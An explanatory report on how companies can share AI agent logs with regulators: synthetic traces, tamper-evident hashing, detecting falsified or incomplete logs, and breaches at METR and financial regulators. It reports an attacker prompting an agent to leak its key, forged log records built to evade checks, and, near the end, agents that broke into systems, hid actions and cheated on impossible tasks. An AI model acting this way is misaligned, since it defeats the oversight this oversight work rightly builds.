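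An overseer needs to know whether the company's actual agent produced a synthetic log. If the company ran that agent for invented customers, every mistake in the log is one the agent really made. But if a model wrote both the request and the agent's response, the log shows only that model's prediction of what an agent would do. In their study of what tool calls reveal, Duan and colleagues ran agents with real tools for invented users. They matched the users to population statistics and hid the users' profiles from the agents.

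Written or simulated traces are still useful for building software. *SimTrace* (2026) starts with real records of people shopping online, removes identifying details, builds a simulated copy of the website and has an agent imitate the shoppers. Models trained on the resulting traces performed about as well on several tasks as models trained on real ones. Adding synthetic traces to real ones improved predictions of a shopper's next action by 11.0%. The experiments covered only online shopping, and the method needs real logs. A model can also score well on next-action prediction mostly by getting typical behaviour right, while a regulator usually wants to know about unusual behaviour.

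*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) uses an image model to create the screens an agent sees, including chats and shopping pages with made-up private details. The paper describes plans to publish these traces because they contain no real person's information, but says the data need more cleaning before anyone trains a model on them. An auditor could use traces like these to test redaction software before receiving a real log.

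Synthetic traces can still expose sensitive data. A generator trained on Ana's run could reproduce her separation in an artificial one. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) found that attackers can work out whether a particular person's data helped to train a generator of synthetic location trails, and the same may be true of agent traces. A company can reduce this risk by training the generator with differential privacy, but the added noise affects rare events most.

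### Why rare failures disappear or multiply

The invoice error occurred in 0.12% of runs. A synthetic log of 1,000 runs generated at exactly that rate would contain about one error, so it would be no better for counting errors than a random sample of 1,000 real runs. It could easily contain none, and about 12% of such logs would contain three or more, suggesting a rate at least 2.5 times the true one.

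Generating 50,000 synthetic runs would solve the sampling problem but not the others. A model that learns what usually happens may omit the 60 failures as if they were errors in the data. Privacy protection can also remove them by design. SHIP, for example, keeps a category discovered in the data only if its noisy count passes a threshold, so it would probably drop a type of failure that happened twice.

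Generators can also invent failures. SHIP replaces categories removed by the threshold with others that a model suggests from its general knowledge, and noise could then give a category that never occurred a count above zero. Similarly, if noise makes an empty group look large enough to publish, Urania fills it with random keywords. Neither fault is serious in a study of broad trends, but a regulator might spend weeks investigating an error that no customer experienced.

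The details of each synthetic failure would be unreliable too. One synthetic trace might show the agent searching by surname without any timeout, because the generator had learned that some runs contain surname searches but not that timeouts trigger them. The regulator could conclude that the company's timeout fix had addressed only part of the problem, and it could check this only by looking at the real runs.

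### Which tasks suit each method

| What the company shares | Good for | Not good for | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a system like Clio | Discovering unexpected uses and problems across a large log | Measuring a rare failure, or proving what one agent did | Showing what customers ask for, and which tasks often go wrong |
| Counts with differential privacy | Publishing totals and large trends | Small groups, or many separate questions | Telling the public that there were about 60 errors |
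| Synthetic traces | Building and testing tools, training staff, planning queries | Estimating a failure rate or finding its cause | Letting the regulator write its programs before it sees real traces |
| Real agent runs with invented customers | Testing whether a fix works | Counting past errors | Forcing timeouts and checking whose invoices the agent sends |

The company could give the regulator 1,000 synthetic traces on the first day, while lawyers are still negotiating the terms of access. The traces should use the same field names and formats as the real log, but the company should set their failure rate well above 0.12% and label them to say so. The regulator could use them to debug its program for counting timeouts that led to surname searches, before the company runs it on the real log.

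The regulator has to read the trace of Ana's run to establish why she received Andre's invoices. Summary statistics would combine her run with thousands of others, noise added to them would hide whether it was included at all, and a synthetic trace would describe an invented run.

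## Proving that the shared logs are complete and unaltered

The regulator can rely on Ana's trace only if nobody has changed it since the agent's software wrote it, and on the count of 60 errors only if no runs are missing. Altered traces and missing runs are separate problems, with different people or programs at fault.

| What could go wrong | Who could be at fault | In the invoice case | What would reveal it |
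|---|---|---|---|
| An event never reached the log | The agent, or the software that runs it | The software saves the first search but not the second | Someone else's record of the same event |
| A relevant trace never reached the regulator | The exporter, meaning the person or program that selects and copies traces | The export skips runs that ended in an error | The regulator's own search and random sample |
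| A record changed after the software wrote it | The log holder, or the exporter while redacting | An employee adds an account number to the second search | A code calculated from the original log and kept by an outsider |

None of these requires bad faith. An export that ends the month in the wrong time zone could lose several hours of runs.

### Hash chains and timestamps

A hash function calculates a digest, usually called a hash, from any data. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32-byte hashes. Any change to the data gives a completely different hash, and finding two inputs with the same hash should be practically impossible.

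Suppose the software stored Ana's run as eight records: (1) her request, (2) the first search, (3) the timeout, (4) the model's reasoning, (5) the second search, (6) Andre's invoices, (7) the command to send the e-mail and (8) the e-mail tool's confirmation. To build a hash chain, the software hashes record 1 to get h₁. It then joins h₁ to record 2 and hashes them together to get h₂, and continues in the same way:

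hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ record i)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The last hash, h₈, therefore depends on all eight records.

If an employee adds Ana's account number to record 5, the record no longer matches its stored hash, h₅. But an employee who controls the log can quickly recalculate h₅ through h₈ to make the chain look valid again. Deleting records 7 and 8 is even easier, because the first six still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for agents that design DNA, therefore lets a checker compare the log with the latest hash and record count obtained from a separate source.

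An independent timestamping service can provide that outside evidence. The company sends the service h₈, and the service adds the date and signs both without seeing Ana's messages. In the EU, timestamps from an officially qualified service carry a legal presumption of integrity, according to *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions against signed permissions. A timestamp protects existing records only from the moment it is issued, so a company that sends one hash a day can still rewrite that day's records before sending it.

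### Merkle trees

To check record 5 against h₈, the regulator would also need every later record, including Andre's invoices. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record separately to get a₁ to a₈, then hashes these in pairs to get b₁ to b₄. It hashes b₁ to b₄ in pairs to get c₁ and c₂, then hashes those together to get a single root, R.

To prove that record 5 belongs to the tree, the company hands over the record and three hashes: a₆, b₄ and c₁. The regulator then works upwards:

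1. Hash record 5 to get a₅.
2. Hash a₅ with a₆ to get b₃.
3. Hash b₃ with b₄ to get c₂.
4. Hash c₁ with c₂, and compare the result with the timestamped root.

If anyone has changed record 5, the last step gives the wrong root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 16 levels holds up to 65,536 entries, so the regulator can check one entry among 50,000 with 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. If each entry is the root of one run's own small tree, the 16-level tree covers the whole month. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed about 3 kilobytes of proof. It also notes that Merkle trees already protect the public log of certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

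### What current designs cost

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined both methods. Their software chains an agent's records, builds a Merkle tree for every 100, and publishes each batch's root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They tested it by tampering with a 10,000-record log at ten positions. The chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last record because no later hash depended on it. With Merkle trees added, the software caught every edit and deletion. Only the published roots revealed a rival version of the log whose hashes were consistent with each other.

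Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At the assumed fees, publishing the roots for 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If each of the 50,000 invoice runs had eight records, the month would need about 19 seconds of recording time in total, 205 megabytes of storage and $9 in fees on the cheap network. The tests used mostly artificial workloads on one computer, but these monthly figures could be many times higher in practice and still be small.

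The invoice company does not need a blockchain because the regulator can keep the root itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between parties that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format to the IETF, which sets internet standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, while obtaining an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so a company should timestamp records in batches. For high-risk systems, the draft requires one record before an action such as sending an e-mail and another afterwards, so a "before" record without a matching "after" record would point to a gap in the log.

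The invoice company may not have hashed any records during the month. Hashes made now can reveal later changes but not earlier ones. The regulator should therefore ask for a Merkle root and the number of runs on the first day, when it orders the company to preserve the log.

### Checking a record with parts removed

Redacting a record changes its hash, so the regulator's copy of Ana's trace would fail the check even if the company had been honest. The company can solve this by hashing each field separately when it first writes the record. It adds a random string, called a salt, to each field:

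field hash = H(salt ‖ field name ‖ value)

The record's hash is then a hash of all its field hashes. For Ana's second search, the company could reveal two fields and hide the other two.

| Field in record 5 | Original value | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Customer search | The value and its salt |
| Account number | None | The value and its salt |
| Surname | Lima | Only the field hash |
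| Postcode | Ana's postcode | Only the field hash |

The regulator hashes the two open fields and combines the results with the hashes of the two hidden fields to get the record's original hash, which it can check against the root. The regulator now knows that the logged search had no account number, without learning the surname.

The salt serves the same purpose as the secret key used for pseudonyms. Without it, anyone could hash a list of e-mail addresses and check whether any hash matches Ana's. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all. OpenWallet Foundation's *selective disclosure mechanics* gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses. RFC 9901, an IETF standard for revealing chosen fields of a signed record, requires each salt to be random, at least 128 bits long and never reused,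 according to the OpenWallet Foundation's summary.

Sharif's draft replaces inputs, outputs and tool arguments with unsalted hashes. Someone who sees such a hash can recover a short or predictable original by hashing guesses until one matches, though the draft says of a similar hash that it "cannot be reversed". *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, adds a fresh 32-byte salt to each tool call's arguments, so an agent can reveal the relevant calls and keep the others hidden.

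The company should hash the complete record and redact only the copy it shares. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) warns that if a company redacts before logging, the log no longer commits to what happened and an auditor cannot tell what is missing. If the law requires erasure, the company can delete a field's value and salt but keep the hash, and the rest of the record will still pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, similarly erases encrypted contents and leaves the hash chain intact.

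Ana's request is free text, so if the software hashed it as one field, the company must reveal or hide the whole message. The software could avoid this by hashing each sentence separately. The pseudonym "C-17" was not in the original trace, so no hash covers it unless the software also logged the pseudonym. If it did not, the regulator can check pseudonyms only in the 40 raw traces it reads.

### An intact log can still be false

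A hash shows that a record has not changed since someone hashed it, but the record may have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the software around a coding agent so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The software's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

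Ordinary software can also lose records by accident. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the widely used coding agent SWE-agent produced logs that looked complete but omitted tool calls the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected the model's replies, often because they contained several calls at once, and had saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one thing in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

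*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two authorised e-mails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends an unauthorised e-mail but doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so no test that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases. Signatures and hash chains don't help because they protect the same two entries in both. To detect the omission, the regulator needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes.

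Dai and colleagues built such a record by logging, outside the agent's software, everything that passed between the agent and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared the two logs in both directions, using rules fixed before the runs. They detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An AI attacker that knew the rules found one weakness. All 35 forgeries that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record went undetected, but a one-line fix stopped every attempt in the next round.

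In the hardest test, the software reported to both the log and the model that a failed program test had passed, and the record of messages to the model contained the same false result. The outside log had also kept the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which a program test had failed. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to customer service. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that outsiders could check without trusting the framework, so most companies would need to add one.

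### Matching traces to other systems' records

Many companies already have some independent records, because agents act through other systems. In the invoice case, the mail server lists every message the agent's account sent. A program could check that every message has a matching trace, and that every trace reporting an e-mail has a matching message. The database may keep its own list of searches, which would show any surname searches missing from the traces.

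A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not necessarily what caused it. In one of Zhao's examples, the mail system shows four external e-mails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The company can rule out the last explanation in future by giving the agent an account that nobody else uses.

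If the company buys its model from a developer, the developer's bill shows how much the agent used it. The regulator can compare that with the total in the traces without seeing any customer data. The comparison would reveal a missing week of traces, but repeated calls after errors could easily hide a gap of 60 runs. If the developer keeps copies of the calls, those are much better evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs and found that they matched the outside log exactly.

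How much these records prove depends on who controls them. If the company runs its own mail server, an employee could delete a message and its trace together. Records from a separate team are therefore better, and records obtained directly from an outside e-mail provider are better still. A developer investigating its own agent cannot count its own model records as independent. The regulator can also check the traces against complaints it has received, since every customer who complained to it about an e-mail from the agent should appear in a trace.

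### Letting the regulator search and draw the sample

Even a complete log is of little use if the company chooses which parts to hand over. The regulator should write the search and have it run on the whole log, and should keep the search program's code so that it can repeat the test. It should also draw its own random sample, in this order:

1. The company gives the regulator the Merkle root and the number of runs.
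2. The regulator picks random run numbers.
3. The company produces those traces, each with its 16 hashes.

If the company knew the numbers that select the traces before committing to the root, it could alter those traces first. The regulator should count any trace the company cannot produce as missing and refuse a substitute. In the ChatGPT case, the publishers chose a sample and complained that OpenAI's replacements had changed it.

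A sample from the company's own list cannot reveal runs that are absent from the list. To find those, the regulator should pick 300 random messages from the mail server and look for the trace behind each one. If 1% of messages had no trace, the chance of finding a trace for all 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. If none is missing, the regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If one is missing, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the regulator also knows that the log has at least one hole to explain.

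Rare gaps, like rare errors, are easy to miss in a sample. If the company had deleted the traces of another 60 wrong e-mails, 300 checks would have only a 30% chance of including at least one of them. The regulator should match whole lists wherever software can do it, and use the sample for checks that need a person, such as opening an attachment to see whether its owner is the one named in the trace.

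### Proving an answer without opening the log

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs could let the regulator check the result of a query without reading the log, but neither can recover an event that was never logged.

Secure hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, and signs a statement of which program ran. The company could load the log into such a machine, and the regulator could use the signed statement to confirm that its own query produced the answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes running an AI auditor inside the machine. The auditor reads the hidden files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

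Rowstron tried this on the published code of 21 research papers, asking whether each codebase implemented its paper. The auditor always detected when code was paired with the wrong paper. But 18 answers to broader questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, changed between the two rounds although the code had not. The experiment only simulated the secure hardware and sent the files' contents to an outside model, so it tested the questioning but not whether the files would stay secret. A limit of 80 bits protects a large codebase fairly well but does little to protect a customer, because a single "true" could confirm that Ana had separated.

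The log holder may also own the machine and have physical access to it. Researchers have broken the protection of server memory by attaching a device to the memory's wiring, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its secure hardware is not meant to stop physical attacks and that it plans no fix. An independent organisation should therefore house the machine.

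A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than a trusted machine, to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could answer "60" and prove that this is the correct count of mismatched customers in the log with the agreed root. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) proved answers to ordinary database queries on part of a standard benchmark. *V3DB* (2026) proves the results of searches by similarity of meaning, and *VerfGraph* (2026) proves answers to queries on databases of linked items, which resemble the linked steps of a trace.

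Simple proofs are already fast. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) had one agent prove to another that a customer's order was within a limit without revealing the amount. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check. A count across 50,000 runs would take far more computing. Gopalakrishna also warns that such a proof concerns the value someone committed to, which may differ from the value in the original system. If the log wrongly lists Andre's invoices as Ana's, a company acting in good faith can produce a valid proof of a wrong count.

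Some questions also need human judgement, such as whether a lawyer who received a customer's documents had permission. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that checks relying on an outside judge cannot, in general, keep the underlying data secret from the person checking the answer. Such checks can keep it secret if the judge signs each answer. An independent reviewer could read the doubtful traces and sign a verdict on each. The company could then prove the total to the regulator without showing it the traces, although the reviewer would still have to read what the customers wrote.

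## Keeping the logs safe after they are shared

Once the regulator has its own copy of the logs, attackers have a second place to steal them from. METR is a likely target because it holds unpublished material from several AI companies. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May.

### Two incidents at METR

The March theft began on a personal cloud server, where a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents. The researcher had put them behind a Google login, but the app, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the app. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to reach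 its model, and used that key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

The stolen key gave access only to public models. The developer had given METR free credits, so there was no bill that could have revealed the theft, and the key had no spending limit. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, so the theft looked like ordinary work.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach unreleased models. The hackers used agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The queries should have returned only published data, but a bug could also expose unpublished results. The database also contained some sensitive model outputs that someone had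 put there by mistake.

METR took nearly all its public services offline after the tip, but restored this one a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.

METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. The May attackers had tried the faulty service in passing. To steal the outputs, they would have had to discover the bug, identify the right transcripts and download them without triggering an error, which METR considers highly unlikely. That assessment seems reasonable, but METR was lucky that the researcher found the bug first.

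METR has since moved its public apps to a separate environment, so a mistake in one cannot expose internal data. It clarified its rules on keeping its keys or data on personal machines, and it now reviews any app a researcher wants to make public. It added spending alerts where it could, made its credentials expire sooner and hired a head of security.

### METR's protections as a model

METR sorts the data it receives and produces into four categories, and keeps the top two behind internal barriers.

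| METR's category | What it includes | Nearest match in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Published results and transcripts | The regulator's published findings |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models, and keys to those models | Test runs on invented customers |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models or with a hidden chain of thought, and keys to such models or to models without their usual safeguards | Redacted traces |
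| 4. Highly sensitive information | Companies' secrets, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents | Original traces |

These categories mostly reflect the harm a leak would do to an AI company. If the invoice company's agent ran on a public model, METR's definitions could put Ana's trace in category 2, even though it includes her separation and Andre's bank details. A regulator that copies the scheme should put anything a customer wrote in one of the top two categories.

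A separate METR policy has six confidentiality levels, from public information to information restricted to a single project. METR marks documents and chat channels with their level, so staff don't have to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its outputs, and they work on a private copy of the analysis code.

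Much of the policy aims to stop staff from revealing information by accident. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them that a meeting room's display may show calendar entries, and that saying METR has no access to one model can reveal something about the others. Staff also record slips and near misses.

METR collects activity logs from most of its platforms in one monitoring system, which checks them for signs of stolen accounts or unauthorised access. The system escalates any alert that nobody resolves within 12 hours.

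An outside auditor judged METR's controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* does not cover whether those controls worked in practice, and it excludes developers' test systems. The March theft took place on a researcher's own server, so a log holder that receives such a report should ask which systems the audit left out.

### Breaches at two financial regulators

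Government overseers have also lost sensitive records. Listed companies file their reports through EDGAR, a system run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can send a test file first to check that EDGAR will accept it, and some have included real earnings they had not yet announced. In 2016 a hacker stole such files through a software flaw in the part of EDGAR that handles them, ABA Banking Journal reported.

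The SEC (2019) alleges that traders used the stolen figures ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The agency detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not discover the trading until August 2017. Testing the system with invented figures would have worked just as well and given the hacker little to sell.

The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, lasted from May 2023 to February 2025 (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025). The intruders got in through a service account, which is an account used by software. It had administrator powers but no second login check (Osterman Research, *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, 2025). The intruders monitored the e-mail of over 100 officials and took more than 150,000 messages (Bloomberg figures, cited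 in American Banker, *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*). The messages included highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed the strange activity and told the OCC on 11 February 2025. The OCC shut the account the next day. In its first public notice, two weeks later, it mentioned only a limited number of e-mail accounts, but in April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the breach was a major incident. On 14 April it wrote to bank chief executives that it was still working out what the stolen messages contained. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and BNY Mellon reportedly paused some of their electronic sharing with the agency.

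In February 2026 a security researcher found a flaw in BankNet, a portal that banks use to send files to the OCC. The agency fixed it the next day but kept BankNet and related systems offline while staff reviewed months of activity logs. The OCC (2026) needed those logs to conclude that only the researcher had got in and that nobody had taken any data.

That July, the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) agreed on ways to take fewer copies of sensitive documents. Under their *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), a bank can tell examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or details of security weaknesses. The examiners may then read them at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need one for the official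 record.

In *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, recommends that firms show examiners most of their sensitive material in firm-hosted applications that record each view and restrict copying. If a regulator takes a copy, the two sides should agree in writing on where to store it, who can see it and when to destroy it.

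SIFMA also says that firms should not share the results of simulated break-ins, and that the risk of a leak outweighs any examiner's need to see plans for replacing executives. An AI company could use the same argument to hide an agent's failures, so the regulator should have the final say on what it sees.

### Why the SEC removed names from its trading log

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives regulators a log of every order to buy or sell American shares or options, and of every later change, transfer, cancellation or trade. The SEC required it in 2012 because tracing an order through separate markets' records was slow and error-prone. The CAT was fully running by July 2024 and collected 154 trillion events that year, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

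The CAT was originally meant to hold investors' names, addresses, birth dates, account numbers and Social Security numbers in a separate database from the trades. In 2020 the SEC let the CAT drop the account and Social Security numbers and reduce birth dates to years. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most American investors. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) then ended the collection of these details for all customers and provided for deleting those already stored.

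The SEC said it made the 2025 change because attackers had become more sophisticated and because regulators could still get a name from the broker fairly efficiently when they needed one.

Regulators using the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) can still follow one customer across many brokers. The broker scrambles the customer's Social Security number and sends only the result, so the CAT never receives the original number. A separate part of the CAT scrambles the result again to create a pseudonym, which it links to all that customer's orders and never shares with the broker. An investigator who sees a suspicious pattern asks the broker for the customer's name.

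CAT LLC (2025), the company that operates the log, reports that four US senators objected to leaving out personal details. They warned in a May 2025 letter that the omission could make it harder for the SEC to understand market events and pursue wrongdoers. The omission does at least slow investigators down, since brokers normally have ten business days to answer a request through an older system called electronic blue sheets.

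The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that one response in that older system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. Some of the risk has therefore moved from the log to the responses to requests for names. This is still an improvement, because someone who intercepts a response gets only the customers in one request, not every investor in the country.

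In March 2026, the SEC shortened the time that the CAT must keep data, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The SEC then asked the public how long regulators should keep data they download, whether using AI to analyse the data should affect that period, and how to stop officials from using the log to target people out of personal or political hostility. The review was still under way in August, when the SEC's chairman called for fundamental changes to the CAT (Atkins, 2026, in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

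A company can also keep the names to itself when it shares an agent log, but the log's records need weaker links between them. Market investigators need one lasting pseudonym per customer because they look for patterns across months of trading. In the invoice case, the pseudonyms change with every run.

### Leaks of AI conversations

AOL deliberately published the search histories from which people were identified, but conversations with AI systems have more often become public by accident. In January 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database exposed over a million lines of data, including users' chats, secret keys and details of the company's systems, according to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*. Wiz's researchers could read the data with simple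 queries.

In mid-2025, some ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had created links to share the conversations and ticked a box that let search engines list them, perhaps without realising what that meant. Anyone could then read whole conversations, some about mental health. OpenAI removed the option soon after journalists reported this.

Later that year, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers among the data that may have leaked, but no chats, passwords or keys. Mixpanel could not leak chats because OpenAI had not sent it any. But Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data only 16 days after noticing the break-in, and until then OpenAI could not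 know exactly whom to warn.

### What a sharing agreement should require

The agreement should list the few records that the overseer may keep on its own systems, and everything else should stay in the secure room. The overseer should also check what it receives and return anything it did not ask for. METR's database contained sensitive outputs and EDGAR's test files contained real earnings, though nobody needed the data in either place.

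No single login should give access to everything, as one nearly did at the OCC. The company should keep the key used to replace customers' identities with pseudonyms, much as brokers keep investors' names, and must not destroy it before the case ends. Each set of traces should have its own encryption key, and no one administrator should hold them all. METR encrypts certain sensitive files so that only authorised devices can open them. A thief who gains access only to the storage therefore cannot read them.

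A company that shares its logs has a fair claim to know who reads its customers' traces. To keep the regulator's searches private, an independent organisation could hold the full access log and give the company only a daily summary of who logged in, when, and how many traces they opened. The company could see the full log once the investigation is over. The system should also raise an alarm when someone opens more traces than planned. METR might have caught its thief within days if the stolen key had had a limit.

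The agreement should set a date for deleting the logs, including any backups, notes and suppliers' copies. If nobody knows when the case will end, the two sides can follow SIFMA's suggestion and set dates for reviewing what the overseer still needs. They should first check that the overseer may legally delete the records, because public-records law can prevent this. Robert Cook, who heads the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, pointed out in *Eliminating All PII from CAT* that record-keeping rules forced the CAT to keep old personal data even after the SEC had largely stopped requiring new data.

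A regulator can delete its copies of the traces and keep the month's Merkle root, the one hash that commits the company to the whole log. If a court later asks for Ana's trace, the company can produce its own copy and the regulator can check it against the root.

When the deadline for reporting a breach starts matters as much as how long it is. The bank regulators promised in July to warn affected banks within 72 hours. According to their press release, OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), the 72 hours start when the agency discovers the breach. Under the statement itself, they start only after the agency has also identified the affected banks. The OCC was still reviewing the stolen messages two months after it found the 2025 breach, so under the statement's wording, the 72 hours might not have begun by then for some banks.

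An agreement for agent logs should start the deadline for notifying the company of a breach when the overseer first has good reason to suspect one, and require a fuller notice later. The overseer's suppliers should accept the same deadline. Early notice is especially important when the records are pseudonymised, because the regulator does not know that C-17 is Ana, so only the company can warn her.

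AI analysis tools need their own rules, because giving a trace to one may send a copy to another company. The safest choice is a downloadable model that runs inside the secure room with no internet connection. If the overseer needs a stronger model, its contract with the provider should forbid training on the traces and require zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the text after answering. A promise to delete the text later is weaker, because a court can order the provider to keep it, as one did with ChatGPT users' deleted chats in 2025. The provider should not be the company under investigation, because that company might be able to read the overseer's questions.

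A trace can also contain instructions that a stranger planted for an AI to read, so the tool should hold no passwords or keys and have no way to send messages. The agent in METR's March incident could give away a key only because it had one. The tool's summaries and search indexes may repeat customers' details, so the overseer should delete them along with the traces.

### The terms in the invoice case

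| Term | What the company and the regulator agree |
|---|---|
| Records the regulator holds | A run number and pseudonyms for each of the 50,000 runs, and notes that a checker has cleared |
| Records it reads in place | 120 redacted traces and 40 originals, in the secure room |
| Keys | The company keeps the pseudonym key. Opening an original takes two officials, each with a separate key |
| Access log | An independent organisation keeps the full list and sends the company daily totals. An attempt to open a 161st file raises an alarm |
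| Deletion | 30 days after the last appeal or the deadline for one, including backups. The regulator keeps the Merkle root and its published findings |
| Breach notice | Within 72 hours of a well-founded suspicion. The company then warns its customers |
| AI tools | A downloaded model may read the redacted traces in the secure room, but not the originals |

Someone who broke into the regulator's system would find 50,000 rows of pseudonyms and could see that about 60 runs involved more than one customer, but not who the customers were. The notes might reveal more, even after being checked. Someone who stole everything in the secure room would get traces of 120 runs, or 0.24% of the month's total, with only 40 of those in their original form.

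The company's own log, with all 50,000 original traces, would still be the largest store of private data. The regulator's order to preserve the log prolongs the risk to that data, because the company can't delete old runs on its usual schedule. As soon as the regulator has settled the count and finished its checks, it should therefore lift the order for all but the 120 runs that may become evidence.

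## What happened when AI companies let outside investigators in

A regulator can order a company to preserve its logs and produce evidence from them. The outsiders who have so far read agents' traces inside AI companies had no such powers, so they had to negotiate what they could read and publish. METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face describes one of these negotiations in unusual detail.

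### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood began work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. This was reasonable, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

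OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This period included the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or similar behaviour during training since May. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An outline that METR had published shortly before included training and wider patterns.

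Three people could not have covered everything in six days, so it made sense to agree on the questions beforehand. But the company under investigation set the limits of the investigation. Anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI could have stopped the attack has to rely on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

### What the investigators could read

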